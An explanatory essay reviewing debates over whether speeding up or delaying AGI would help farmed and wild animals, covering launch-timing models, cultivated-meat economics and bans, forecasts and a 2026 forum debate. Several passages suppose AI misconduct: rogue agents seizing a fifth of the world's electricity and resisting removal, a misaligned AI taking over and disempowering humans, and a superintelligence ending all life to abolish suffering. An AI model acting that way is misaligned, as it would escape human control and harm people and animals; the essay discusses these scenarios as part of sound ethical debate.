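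Adding animals in this way creates a problem, because a model restricted to existing individuals should ignore chickens that have not hatched yet. Anyone who counts those chickens has to explain why unborn people don't count too. If unborn people do count, the calculation goes back to the 2003 one. One possible answer is Elmore's asymmetry between creating miserable lives and failing to create happy ones. This lets future chickens count without counting future happy people, but it also counts any future people or AIs who would suffer, and they may matter more than the chickens.

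### Who may take the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström admits that Bostrom has greatly influenced his thinking about AI, but he is appalled by the new paper. He thinks most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in the model. If people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects few would give a number. Many also care about what happens after their deaths, which the model excludes.

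Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular ethical view. Replying to similar complaints on a forum, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse that ethical view alone, but considers it part of a more plausible position. He had planned to analyse future generations too, but the paper grew too long. The accusation is only partly fair, since the paper's title refers to existing people and its conclusion disclaims any particular policy. Still, readers are more likely to repeat its phrases about harbours and surgery than the assumptions behind them.

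Consent is Häggström's other main concern. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers a bit much, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A patient can decide for herself whether to have surgery, but nobody can launch a superintelligence only for those who want one. (A human majority could not consent on behalf of farmed animals either, though they too would live with the result.)

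One critic raised a different objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of extinction could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% gaining 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second option horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, since the survivors could have descendants. The critic concluded that it makes little sense to accept the first option while rejecting the second.

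Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the later models consider other things that matter. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results are the same. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

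The critic replied that the problem remains at lower risks. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in the model still carries a 32% risk of killing everyone. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is also less helpful to a developer who launches a system knowing it has a 32% chance of causing extinction, because it is difficult to describe that as merely letting something happen.

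Even a modest concern for posterity can delay the best date by years. One reader tested what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for people alive now is about eight months away, with a remaining risk of 18.6%. If they accept a tenth less life expectancy, they can wait nearly 11 years, and the risk falls to 6.4%. Whether people would accept this is disputed. Barnett points to falling birth rates as evidence that most care little about the distant future, while his opponents point to nuclear waste and climate policies designed for decades or centuries ahead.

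### When economic growth is worth a risk of extinction

The economist Chad Jones modelled a similar choice in 2024, with income as the main benefit. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends greatly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

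A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, and the planner can stop at any time and keep the gains. Assume first that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and choose units so that a year's growth adds 0.1. If a year of life is worth 6 units at the start, the expected loss from the risk is 1% of that, or 0.06. This is less than the gain from growth, so the planner continues. The expected loss grows as life improves. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10 units, the expected loss equals the 0.1 gain, and the planner stops. The total chance of extinction by then is about 33%.

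If each doubling of income instead adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Nobody knows which assumption better describes people far richer than anyone today, so a model of this kind can support running the AI for decades or hardly at all.

Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI saves lives as well as raising incomes. This agrees with Bostrom's result, which depends mostly on longer lives. But Jones's planner faces a new risk every year the AI runs, so stopping early is safer. Bostrom instead assumes one dangerous launch that becomes safer the longer people wait.

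Neither model includes a term for animal farming. If growth ended it, that benefit would not shrink as people got richer, because a caged hen gains as much from release however much her owner earns. But the benefit depends on growth ending farming, and a planner who stopped the AI before that happened would have taken the risk without helping the animals.

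## Whether AGI would end factory farming (2024 to 2026)

Every argument for accelerating AGI to help animals assumes that AGI would probably end factory farming. Effective altruists who work on AI tend to accept this assumption, while those who work on animals mostly don't. An animal advocate who noticed the split in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected biases on both sides. The advocate suggested that animal advocates want their work to keep mattering, and that other effective altruists have seen less of how firmly people prefer meat from animals and may be too sure that the future will be extremely strange.

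### How farming might end

People most often suggest that AGI could end factory farming by making cultivated meat cheap. The meat's cells grow in steel tanks called bioreactors and feed on a nutrient liquid called the medium. AGI could find hardier cells and cheaper media, and robots might eventually build and run the factories.

AI might also persuade people to stop eating animals. One forum participant doubted this, comparing meat eaters to devout parents. If a superintelligence told such parents that their faith was unfounded, they would probably stop using it or switch to an AI that agreed with them. Someone attached to the idea of happy animals in a pasture could do the same. The meat industry would have the same persuasive tools, and more money to spend on them.

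If AGI made everyone very rich, the extra cost of space and veterinary care might become negligible, which could remove much of the suffering without closing the farms. Lewis Bollard, who has directed farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, is unconvinced. In his newsletter *What could AI mean for animals?*, he notes, much as Anthis did, that the world can already afford to end factory farming and chooses not to. An industry that won't pay for air conditioning or fire sprinklers may not pay for many other improvements, even if they cost little.

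Biological humans might stop running the world, which would leave few customers for meat. A company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots, which don't eat, rather than spend a fortune making the planet habitable for human miners. Some people in AI safety expect humans to become as marginal as the Amish are now, or to disappear, even if AI goes well. This startled one animal advocate, who had thought people in AI safety were trying to prevent humans from disappearing. Law and custom could slow the change. According to another participant, American ports have had to keep paying dockers whose jobs machines had taken over, and similar rules could require companies to send people into space. Farms could also last for centuries on Earth while digital minds settled everywhere else.

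### What cultivated meat costs

*AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026) reviewed the industry for Rethink Priorities. A widely cited 2021 model put production costs at $37 a kilogram with worldwide output of 100 million kilograms a year. Several companies now claim to have beaten its assumptions, mostly by lowering the cost of the growth medium, which accounts for roughly 55 to 95% of operating costs. A peer-reviewed analysis funded by Believer Meats put the medium at $0.63 a litre, the British firm Meatly reports 22 pence, and Clever Carnivore claims seven cents.

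Most of these figures come from companies that need investors, and a price per litre can mislead. If growing a kilogram of meat takes 40 litres of a medium that costs $0.10 a litre, but only ten litres of one that costs $0.30, the first medium costs $4 per kilogram of meat and the second $3.

The shortage of bioreactors may be harder to fix. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that producing just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's present capacity, at current productivity. At that rate, producing 30% would take 1,100 to 4,400 times that capacity, or 110 to 440 times if AGI made the cells ten times as productive. But bioreactors are getting cheaper. Meatly has tested a 320-litre tank that cost £12,500, compared with a typical price of £250,000, and the Australian company Vow built a 20,000-litre tank for under $1 million.

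Funding is also scarce. Investment in cultivated meat companies fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. Believer Meats won American approval and built a plant that could make 12 million kilograms a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after allegedly leaving $34 million in construction bills unpaid.

American shoppers have seen very little cultivated meat. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* describes a one-day sale at a shop in Berkeley, California, in November 2025. A pack of eight meatballs, made of plant protein mixed with cultivated pork fat, cost $13.99.

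AI has had little visible part in any of this so far. Moulange and McAuliffe found hardly any published uses of it by cultivated meat companies, which have little data to train models on and keep what they have secret. In *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, posted in March 2026, Hannah McKay says that AGI might overcome the lack of available data by running its own experiments, and that if the bottleneck were purely scientific, there could be a strong case for just waiting for AGI.

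### AI on livestock farms

Livestock farmers already use AI. Cameras track how long cattle spend eating, and motion sensors on their collars record how long they chew the cud. Electronic ear tags let automatic feeders recognise individual pigs, and fish farmers use underwater microphones and cameras to judge when their fish have eaten enough. These methods are called precision livestock farming.

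Some of these systems help the animals. According to *What could AI mean for animals?*, the company AudioT listens for distress calls among chickens, and another system prompts sows to move when they are about to crush their piglets. But Bollard thinks many more are used to raise output. One Microsoft system helped a shrimp producer increase its yield per acre by 50%, presumably by packing the shrimp closer together.

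The effect on the average animal is hard to predict, because farmers can use the same information in opposite ways. A farmer who uses a model to forecast heat stress might learn that a little more cooling would spare the hens a lot of suffering, or that the cooling bill could be cut without losing many birds.

The effect on the number of animals is easier to guess. Farmers buy these systems mostly to cut costs, and people buy more meat when it is cheaper. Feed makes up 60 to 70% of costs in many livestock businesses, so a system that saved a tenth of the feed would cut total costs by about 6.5%. If we assume, for illustration, that farmers passed on the whole saving and that people bought 0.6% more meat for every 1% fall in price, sales would rise by about 4%. If that happened across all factory farms, they would hold roughly 900 million more land animals at any time, and total suffering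 would rise unless each animal suffered about 4% less.

This complicates the case for delay, because a pause on AGI would probably leave such tools in use. S, the badness of a year of factory farming, could then keep growing during the pause.

AGI would presumably take the same process further. This is a central reason for pessimism in a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who had argued that AI might not make factory farms obsolete. Automated factories and much deeper biological knowledge would make cultivated meat cheap, but they would make farmed meat cheap too. Robots could build and run the sheds, and breeders would understand animal genetics far better. Feed crops such as maize and soya might become the main cost of both kinds of meat.

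Cultivated meat should then have an advantage, because an animal spends part of its feed on growing bones and staying alive. The size of the advantage depends on the species. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth, so even a process that turned all its feed into food would save at most half. Chickens are also fairly efficient, while cattle waste much more. Cultivated meat might therefore compete best with beef, but replacing beef would spare relatively few animals. It might compete worst with the small species that farmers keep in the largest numbers.

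Bollard is more hopeful on this point. He thinks an animal's body limits how efficient farming can become, whereas an AI that starts from cells could combine them into food tastier and more nutritious than anything evolution produced.

### What shoppers would choose

If farmed and cultivated meat both became very cheap, price might stop mattering. The forum reply imagines a millionaire who can buy a year's supply of farmed meat for $10 or of cultivated meat for $10.25, and chooses whichever they prefer. Bentham's Bulldog cites a finding that only 13% of today's consumers would prefer cultivated meat if they could buy it.

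The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, asked Americans who were unlikely to try cultivated meat for their reasons. 37% said they preferred conventional meat, 36% said cultivated meat wasn't natural, and about a quarter said they wanted to support farmers. Moulange and McAuliffe also cite a study in which only about 9% of people would definitely buy cultivated meat but would reject plant-based meat. Cultivated meat may therefore win over few people beyond those who already accept plant-based burgers.

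Surveys are a weak guide to shopping, however. In one study of meal choices, 59% of hypothetical choices were meat-free, compared with 36% of actual sales. That gap suggests people overstate their willingness to give up meat. Another experiment gave people two conventional burgers and told them that one was cultivated, and they rated the "cultivated" one higher for taste. (It came in smaller pieces, which may have made it seem special.)

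One reader of McKay's post couldn't see why shoppers would fear cultivated meat if it looked and tasted the same as what they always bought. Shoppers might never think about the difference unless a label or a campaign drew their attention to it. Producers could also make the choice for them, because cultivated meat would let companies avoid bird flu, antibiotics and slaughterhouses. The same reader expected the big meat firms to welcome a business that patents could protect, even if farmers fought it.

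### Where governments ban it

Eight American states now ban cultivated meat, at least temporarily. Florida and Alabama were first, in 2024, followed by Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas in 2025. Ojo reports in *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat* that South Dakota joined them in March 2026. Its governor vetoed a permanent ban, and legislators settled on a five-year one that runs to the end of June 2031. Violators can face a $500 fine, 30 days in jail or both. Indiana's moratorium ends in June 2027 and the Texas ban in September 2027, unless legislators extend them.

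The Californian company Upside Foods challenged Florida's ban on cell-cultured meat in court. A federal appeals court has ruled that federal meat inspection rules don't override the ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026), which predicts that the decision will encourage other states.

Italy and Hungary have banned the production and sale of cultivated meat, and Romania has proposed to. The European Union has not approved any cultivated meat. Once a product passes the safety assessment, representatives of the member states will vote on it, and at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block approval. Italy, France and Austria, which wrote a joint note of concern in 2024, together have about 30%. Moulange and McAuliffe say experts told them that an EU-wide ban is a real risk.

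The bans so far cover less than 2% of humanity, about 75 million people in the eight US states and some 70 million in Italy and Hungary, which together have around 15% of the EU's population. They matter more for their effect on investors, and as a sign of how governments might react if cultivated meat began to put farmers out of business. McKay expects that success could bring more opposition from the farm lobby. She also sees pressure against bans, because places that allowed the industry would gain jobs and tax revenue that the others gave up. The reader who defended cultivated meat added that no government would protect a more expensive and dirtier industry forever, and that once the EU had approved one product, a company could challenge national bans under single-market law.

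### Comparing the forecasts

The published forecasts are personal judgements, and the forecasters either say so or give no method. Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80% chance that AI leads to cultivated meat, and a 70% chance that cultivated meat then displaces factory farms.

**0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56**

The reply accepts the 80% figure but doubts that people would switch. It gives a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or another method involving no living beings, will supply most of the world's meat.

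**0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32**

Matt Reardon, who has publicly defended the optimistic view, is about 99% sure that AGI would end factory farming, according to one forum participant. He argues that a civilisation able to settle space could get far more from its matter and energy than by terraforming planets for people who eat meat. He thinks only a pathological attachment to tradition would lead it to farm animals instead. The reply is that people defend many traditions that look inefficient, and an AI aligned with human values might help them do so.

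These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The 32% is conditional on humans as we know them still existing, so it corresponds to r rather than q. With a 10% chance of extinction, it gives a q of about 39%. It is also a forecast that most meat will be cultivated, and a great many farms could still be open if that happened. If people ate twice as much meat as they do today and 60% of it was cultivated, farms would still produce 80% as much meat as they do now.

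*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* gives a more than 20% chance that transformative AI will show how to make fully competitive cultivated meat within about 15 years. This is compatible with the more optimistic-sounding 80% figure, which has no deadline.

McKay splits the problem into more steps. She offers the following odds as an example only and says they aren't her forecast.

| Step | Example odds | Chance that every step so far succeeds |
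|---|---:|---:|
| AGI solves the remaining science | 95% | 95% |
| Manufacturing becomes affordable at scale | 85% | 81% |
| Regulators speed up | 50% | 40% |
| Political opposition eases | 40% | 16% |
| Consumers accept the product | 70% | 11% |

If AGI made both technical steps certain, the overall probability would rise only from 11% to 14%, so on these estimates, nearly all the doubt is about people and institutions.

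The multiplication treats the steps as independent, which McKay admits they aren't. If regulators always sped up wherever political opposition eased, the 50% factor would drop out and the total would double to about 23%. But success in manufacturing might frighten farmers into lobbying harder, which would lower the total. One critic also objected to treating each step as a one-time event, because governments can pass a ban, repeal it and pass it again before anything settles. A long chain of steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely, so the 11% estimate is more useful for identifying the obstacles than for judging the odds of overcoming them.

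### Whether ordinary politics would survive

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animals, thinks most of these obstacles would disappear with AGI. He considers only two futures plausible: either AI progress slows, through natural limits or deliberate choice, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. He doesn't find it believable that transformative AI and factory farms would coexist.

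Dickens argues that if AIs think and act a hundred times as fast as people, they could fit 500 years of progress into five. England went from Henry VIII to the internet in that time, and he thinks another five centuries of progress should be enough to produce self-replicating machines that can build almost anything from raw materials. Making cheap cultivated meat would be trivial for them. He also argues that AGI would be more than a faster research laboratory, because it could replace campaigners, regulators and politicians as well as scientists, and unemployment would approach 100%. When McKay wrote that there was no obvious way for AGI to reverse the politics behind the bans, Dickens replied that it wasn't obvious how the politics of 2026 would still have any influence after AGI.

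When a commenter raised the same objection, McKay answered that institutions and tastes might change more slowly than the objection implies. Societies could insist for some time that humans make the final decisions, and people might want the food they know however rich they become. She also uses "AGI" more narrowly than Dickens does, for systems about as capable as skilled professionals. She grants that most of her conclusions probably fail if superintelligence follows soon after AGI.

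Much of the disagreement between McKay and Dickens is about how long the world would stay at the stage she describes. Dickens thinks it would be brief unless society decides to stop. If he is right, the state bans hardly matter. Twenty years at that stage would be long enough for McKay's obstacles to do a lot of harm, and rising incomes during that time could increase demand for meat before alternatives were ready.

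*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* describes futures that Dickens's two options leave out. AI agents might seize a fifth of the world's electricity and be impossible to remove, or people might spend their days staring at addictive nonsense that AI makes for them. Either would make society much worse, but factory farming would probably continue. These examples are less of a problem for Dickens's claim about superintelligence specifically, since neither seems to involve an AI that runs the world.

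Bollard's picture is closer to McKay's. He wrote *What could AI mean for animals?* when some experts still thought AGI might be decades away. He was pessimistic about the near term and somewhat more hopeful about the long run. He doubted that AI would end people's inconsistency about animals, because current systems mostly reflect it. He also doubted that anyone would export factory farms to space, since digital colonists may need no food. He discussed the subject again in August 2025 on the podcast *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*.

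Someone unsure which picture is right can average them. If a world like McKay's and one like Dickens's are equally likely, and q is 32% in the first and 99% in the second, the overall q is about 66%. But a high q in Dickens's world is only partly good news for animals, because he expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out all life on Earth, which would also end factory farming.

### What the forecasts change

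The table uses the three forecasts as values of q in the break-even condition, with the same two example delays. Each entry is the value of V above which the delay does more good than harm.

| Forecast | q | One-year delay removing 1 percentage point of risk | Five-year delay removing 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The forum reply | 32% | 32·S | 1,600·S |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 56% | 56·S | 2,800·S |
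| Matt Reardon | 99% | 99·S | 4,950·S |

The case for speed is about three times as strong under the most optimistic forecast as under the most pessimistic. V varies far more. If an average future year is as good as a year of factory farming is bad, V runs from about 400·S to a billion times S in the earlier examples based on Thorstad's risk levels. Under all three forecasts, the one-year delay is worthwhile at both values of V, while the five-year delay is worthwhile only at the higher one.

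Choosing between the 32% and 99% forecasts changes the decision only for someone whose V falls between the two thresholds, such as a person who values survival at 50·S and is considering the one-year delay. The size of Δp matters more than the choice of forecast, because if a delay removes a tenth as much risk, V must be ten times as large to justify the delay.

The forecasts matter more to people who set the far future aside. With q at 0.5, these people could favour the one-year delay only if a year of human life mattered nearly five times as much as a year on a factory farm. At the forum reply's 32%, that ratio falls to about three, and at Reardon's 99% it rises to nearly ten.

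## Whether a future good for humans would be good for animals (March 2026)

Closing the farms would help only some of the animals that AGI could affect. From 23 to 29 March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." According to *Best of*, a selection of highlights, people wrote 18 posts for the week, including McKay's on cultivated meat. Others gave their reasons in short comments, and much of their disagreement was about human values, wild animals and what "going well" means.

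### What people voted on

The forum put a slider on its front page. Logged-in users could place an icon anywhere between full disagreement and full agreement and attach a comment, which appeared in a discussion thread.

In *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2026), first announced a version of the statement that said AGI would "probably" go well for animals, meaning a 70% chance. A reader objected that this made no sense on a sliding scale, because someone who puts the chance at 60% disagrees outright and someone who puts it at 80% agrees outright. Tremlett removed "probably", but some voters still had the threshold in mind. Dickens, who put the chance at about 70%, wondered whether he should vote in the middle.

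In *AGI & Animals*, Tremlett (2026) explained that he deliberately left the other terms undefined because he expected people to disagree about what AGI is and what it means for it to go well. While he was still choosing the wording, a commenter on *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* warned that a statement too close to people's actual decisions might lead them to defend views they already held.

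The EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) page shows the final vote as a picture of the slider, without numbers. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree".

The voters were self-selected readers of one forum, so their votes are poor evidence of what AGI would do, or even of what effective altruists in general believe. The slider also had no labels for the first few hours, so some early votes may be at the wrong end. The comments are more informative because they give reasons, and the people who write them may be fairly typical voters. In the forum's October 2024 debate on animal welfare and global health, commenters' average vote was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for all 564 votes.

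### Two ways to read the statement

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, voted near the middle because he could read the statement in two ways. The causal reading is that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. The evidential reading is that animals tend to do well in futures where humans do, for whatever reason.

He was more hopeful about the evidential reading. A future that is good for humans probably includes very fast growth and new technology, and he thought a mostly digital or spacefaring society would have little economic use for factory farms. On the causal reading, he worried that developers would align AGI by having it imitate the human values of around 2025. The treatment of animals after that would depend on how human morality developed.

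The two readings can give opposite answers. If any powerful AI, aligned or not, would bring enough growth to make factory farming pointless, farmed animals would do well in nearly every future that was good for humans, so the evidential answer is yes. But alignment, which would make those futures good for humans, would make no difference to the farmed animals, so the causal answer is no.

Someone deciding whether to support alignment research or a delay needs the causal answer, because the decision depends on what the research or delay would change. But most of the percentages people gave during the week are answers to the evidential question.

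### Whether technology will go on harming animals

The most common reason for disagreeing was that industrial technology had made most people richer and healthier but had also made factory farming possible. Adam Kruger slightly agreed at first because he expected AGI to speed up the development of cultivated meat, but he changed to slightly disagreeing after thinking about the last two centuries.

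Erich Grunewald accepted this history but thought it hid some moral progress. He wrote in Tremlett's thread that people probably treat pets and working animals better than they used to, but that technology has outweighed this by making animal products so cheap. He expects the balance to shift eventually, because meat from animals has little room left to improve in taste, price or convenience, while the alternatives have a lot. That should make it easier to act on concern for animals. He compared this to the industrial revolution, which he thinks made many people worse off before it made them better off.

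If Grunewald is right, animals may first face a bad period of unknown length. Kevin Xia thought the most extreme good outcomes for humans would probably end factory farming as a side effect. But he thought many good outcomes would be fairly ordinary, and he saw no strong reason to expect those to help animals. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* raises the same concern about futures in which life is "kind of alright" for humans, for instance because AI remains a tool, while factory farming becomes more entrenched.

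### Whether wiser and richer people would help

OscarD, a participant, thought that extremely cheap intelligence would make the future unlike the past by removing today's constraints and trade-offs. Outcomes would then depend mainly on what people ultimately value, and more people value animal welfare than animal suffering. *animals will be ok if humans are ok late to the debate* adds that if people shared just 1% of extreme abundance with animals, the animals would have extreme abundance too.

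That 1% would help only if people didn't spend the other 99% on things that harm animals. One commenter gave an example in which nobody wants an animal to suffer. People who miss their dead dogs might pay for digital copies. To develop the product, an AI might run 100,000 simulated dog brains, then another 100,000 for the upgrade. Many of the first batch could suffer because of some early mistake and, without a body or voice, be unable to show it. Owners might prefer not to think about how the company had made the copies.

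At a live discussion that Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, hosted, McKay separated five ways in which human success with AGI could help animals:

- people who feel secure may extend their moral concern to more kinds of animal;
- richer people may spend more on animal welfare;
- technology that solves human problems may also replace animal farming;
- better institutions may come to protect animals as well as people;
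- AGI may work out for itself that animal suffering matters, and act on it.

She didn't say which was most likely. On moral concern, she noted that wealthy societies industrialised animal farming even as their people reported more concern for animals. An AGI could reason its way to caring about animals without relying on human values, but she worried that developers would align it with human values instead.

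Alistair Stewart, who works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, was more hopeful. Most people feel at least a little sad when they watch hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, he said. If they had a powerful enough AGI, they could tell it to prevent this without spoiling the beauty of nature, and it would find a way. (He allowed that this might be naive.)

Another participant, Jo_, replied that human intentions have had little to do with total animal welfare, and that it has changed mostly because people used land for their own purposes. People who loved animals might keep a great many alive in bad conditions, while people who disliked wild animals might stop them from spreading and so do less harm.

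Tremlett had a different doubt. If AGI freed humans from all intense suffering, they might lose the ability to imagine what animals go through, and their compassion might fade. Stewart thought this was possible, but said the idea of being tortured horrifies him even though he can't properly imagine it.

### What happens if present values lock in

Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist and strategy researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, gave one of the most detailed answers. In *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?*, he put the chance at about 30%. He started from 50%, the estimate he would expect from someone who knew nothing, and went lower because most of the considerations he found were discouraging.

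He thinks AGI is most likely to go well for humans if developers align it with something close to the values of an average person today. Those values allow factory farming. Surveys find some concern for farmed and wild animals, but people's behaviour suggests that many care very little.

Most organisations that write rules for AI have also overlooked animals. Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. The reviewers also looked at about 70 courses on AI or computing ethics and found none that discussed AI's impact on animals, although one covered wildlife preservation. Since then, Anthropic has added a mention of animal welfare to the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave.

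An AGI with average present-day values would be more worrying if those values locked in, because moral concern would then stop widening. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns that early systems could absorb the idea that animals are resources and quickly build it into new technology, laws and culture. Liedholm thinks animals could still do well by accident, for example if cultivated meat became cheaper, but he doubts accidents would bring them anywhere near the best outcome.

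His 30% also depends on his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they are at least as well off as they are now, but uses a much higher standard for animals. Other participants used different standards.

| Participant | What counts as good for humans | What counts as good for animals | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liedholm | At least as well off as now | A clearly better balance of experiences than today, and positive overall | About 30% |
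| Stewart | No intense suffering, and probably people still in charge without severe inequality of power | An end to animal exploitation and to suffering in the wild | 50% agreement |
| VRehnberg | Survival | Better off than if they were extinct | Probably yes |

Lee Wall, who has worked on aligning AI with animals' preferences, counted a lock-in of present values as bad for humans too. That definition excludes many of the futures Liedholm fears from the question, so Wall and Liedholm could give very different answers even if they expected AGI to do the same things.

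Developers could instead try to give AGI better values than most people have, but this could also be dangerous. Liedholm points to the huge number of very small animals, such as the crustaceans called marine copepods. An AGI that simply added up every creature's welfare might give humanity's share almost no weight and accept human extinction for the sake of the copepods. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, Pearce (2026) wants people to use AI and biotechnology to redesign life so that it no longer involves suffering. But he also lists a superintelligence devoted to abolishing suffering as a possible existential risk, presumably because it could achieve its goal by ending all life.

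Tremlett preferred a corrigible AGI, meaning one that lets people correct it, because he thinks today's values are probably wrong and wants more time to improve them. Stewart feared that whoever controlled such a system might use it to prevent better values from ever taking hold. He also had the impression that concern for animals is much more common at Anthropic than in society as a whole. If so, an AGI with values chosen there might be better for animals than one that obeyed its users.

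### Wild animals on Earth and elsewhere

Tristan Katz argued that the answer should focus on wild animals because most animals are wild. Buhler thought numbers alone didn't establish this, since it also matters how good or bad the animals' lives are. Aidan Kankyoku, who wrote one of the week's posts, could imagine a future in which most animals live on farms, because he thought settlers were more likely to take factory farming to other planets than to take nature. Katz and another participant found that hard to believe. The other participant wrote that people able to build an interstellar ship would hardly fill it with a thousand cows to make cheese.

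People know very little about how to help wild animals on a large scale. OscarD thought almost the only way for things to go well for them was for a superintelligence to reshape the natural world to contain less suffering. Wall also expected AGI to make the problem solvable, but doubted that people would want to solve it. Wall mainly feared that the belief that nature is best left alone would become permanent. A broad moral intuition like that seems more likely to last than a state's ban on cultivated meat.

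Settlers might also take wild animals to other planets. Katz thought they would have good reasons to bring whole ecosystems, such as maintaining a breathable atmosphere. Some people might do it because they love nature, and Wall suggested that others might want entire planets of pets.

For Jo_, this possibility outweighed everything else. Jo_ expected AGI to be good for animals in most scenarios, whether it was friendly to humans or went rogue, but thought the bad scenarios were far worse than the good ones were good. Jo_ put the chance that a rogue AGI would spread biological animals to other planets at 0.1% or less, and thought an AGI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to do so. The argument assumes that wild animals mostly have bad lives.

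To illustrate the argument, suppose the usual outcome has a value of +1 for animals and spreading animals through space has a value of −1,000.

- Rogue AGI: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001
- AGI friendly to humans: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

The friendly AGI is good for animals 99% of the time, but its expected value is far worse than the other AGI's. If spreading animals were only 50 times as bad as the usual outcome is good, the expected values would be about +0.49 for the friendly AGI and +0.95 for the other, so both would be good for animals on average. Nobody knows the right multiple, and Jo_ said the argument was too uncertain to act on.

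Tremlett suggested that the risk might instead come mostly from rogue systems. He argued that only the most capable AGI could transform a planet, and that it is also the hardest to align. Jo_ wasn't sure that misalignment becomes more likely as systems become more capable, or that transforming a planet requires the most capable systems. Tremlett's argument also leaves out motive. People who love nature would have a reason to fill a planet with animals, but a rogue AGI might not, even if it were able to.

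Liedholm thinks an AGI that cares about humans but not animals could be especially bad from the perspective of people who prioritize preventing suffering. Such an AGI could, by accident, remove at most the suffering of the animals on Earth, but there is hardly any limit to how much it could add if it seeded a huge number of planets with life or ran vast numbers of simulated animals.

People who weigh pleasure and pain equally, and don't know which is more common in the wild, can't say whether more wild animals would be good or bad. For them, finding out would be extremely valuable, which is a reason not to let AGI make the decision permanent too early. (Liedholm added later that nearly all future experiences might belong to simulated minds that are neither human nor animal, in which case the fate of animals would say little about how the future went overall.)

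### Buhler's case for suspending judgement

Buhler placed his icon at 0% agreement, which made him look like one of the strongest pessimists. He explained that he confidently rejects the belief that a future good for humans would be good for animals, but doesn't accept the opposite belief either.

One of his arguments is that too many considerations could reverse the answer. AGI might end factory farming, which would be good for animals. But if AGI goes well for humans, the only species that runs farms also survives. Humans might destroy wild habitats, which would be good if wild animals mostly have bad lives, but they might later spread wildlife to other planets, which would be very bad for the same reason.

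Buhler expects every estimate to leave out some consideration of this size. Even with a complete list of considerations, people would have to weigh conflicting evidence by intuition, and he sees little reason to think their intuitions do better than chance. In a post for the debate week, he discussed a writer who was about 65% confident that humans would benefit wild animals by reducing their numbers. Buhler found no reason to consider 65% more reasonable than 37%.

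Suspending judgement is different from putting the chance at 50%. A little favourable evidence should make someone at exactly 50% lean towards yes, but someone who finds every figure from 20% to 80% defensible would still not know which way to lean.

One could reply that people have to act anyway, and that their choices will affect animals whether or not they make an estimate. Liedholm also called himself very uncertain, but gave a number. Buhler answers that nobody should base their priorities on any assumption about this question. That advice seems easier to follow for a donor with other good causes to support than for a government deciding on a pause, because letting AGI arrive on schedule affects animals too.

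Buhler questions leaving animals out of the calculation on the grounds that the effects on them are so unclear. He argues that people could just as well set aside humans and wild animals and count only farmed animals, for whom he thinks the effect is clearest, and that AI safety would then look harmful.

He thinks this because of his other argument. He made it in his post and repeated it in a reply to MaxReith, a participant who had listed the replacement of farmed meat as a possible benefit of AGI. Buhler expects that without safety work, a misaligned AI would take over and probably end farming by killing or disempowering humans. He argues that safety work that prevents this can't be credited with ending farming later, because it is also the reason farming continued.

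Suppose there is a 90% chance that humans would close the farms if they survived. Farming would almost certainly end after a takeover, but it would have a 10% chance of continuing if the takeover were prevented. Preventing the takeover would therefore make farmed animals' prospects slightly worse, even though the evidential answer for them is an encouraging 90%.

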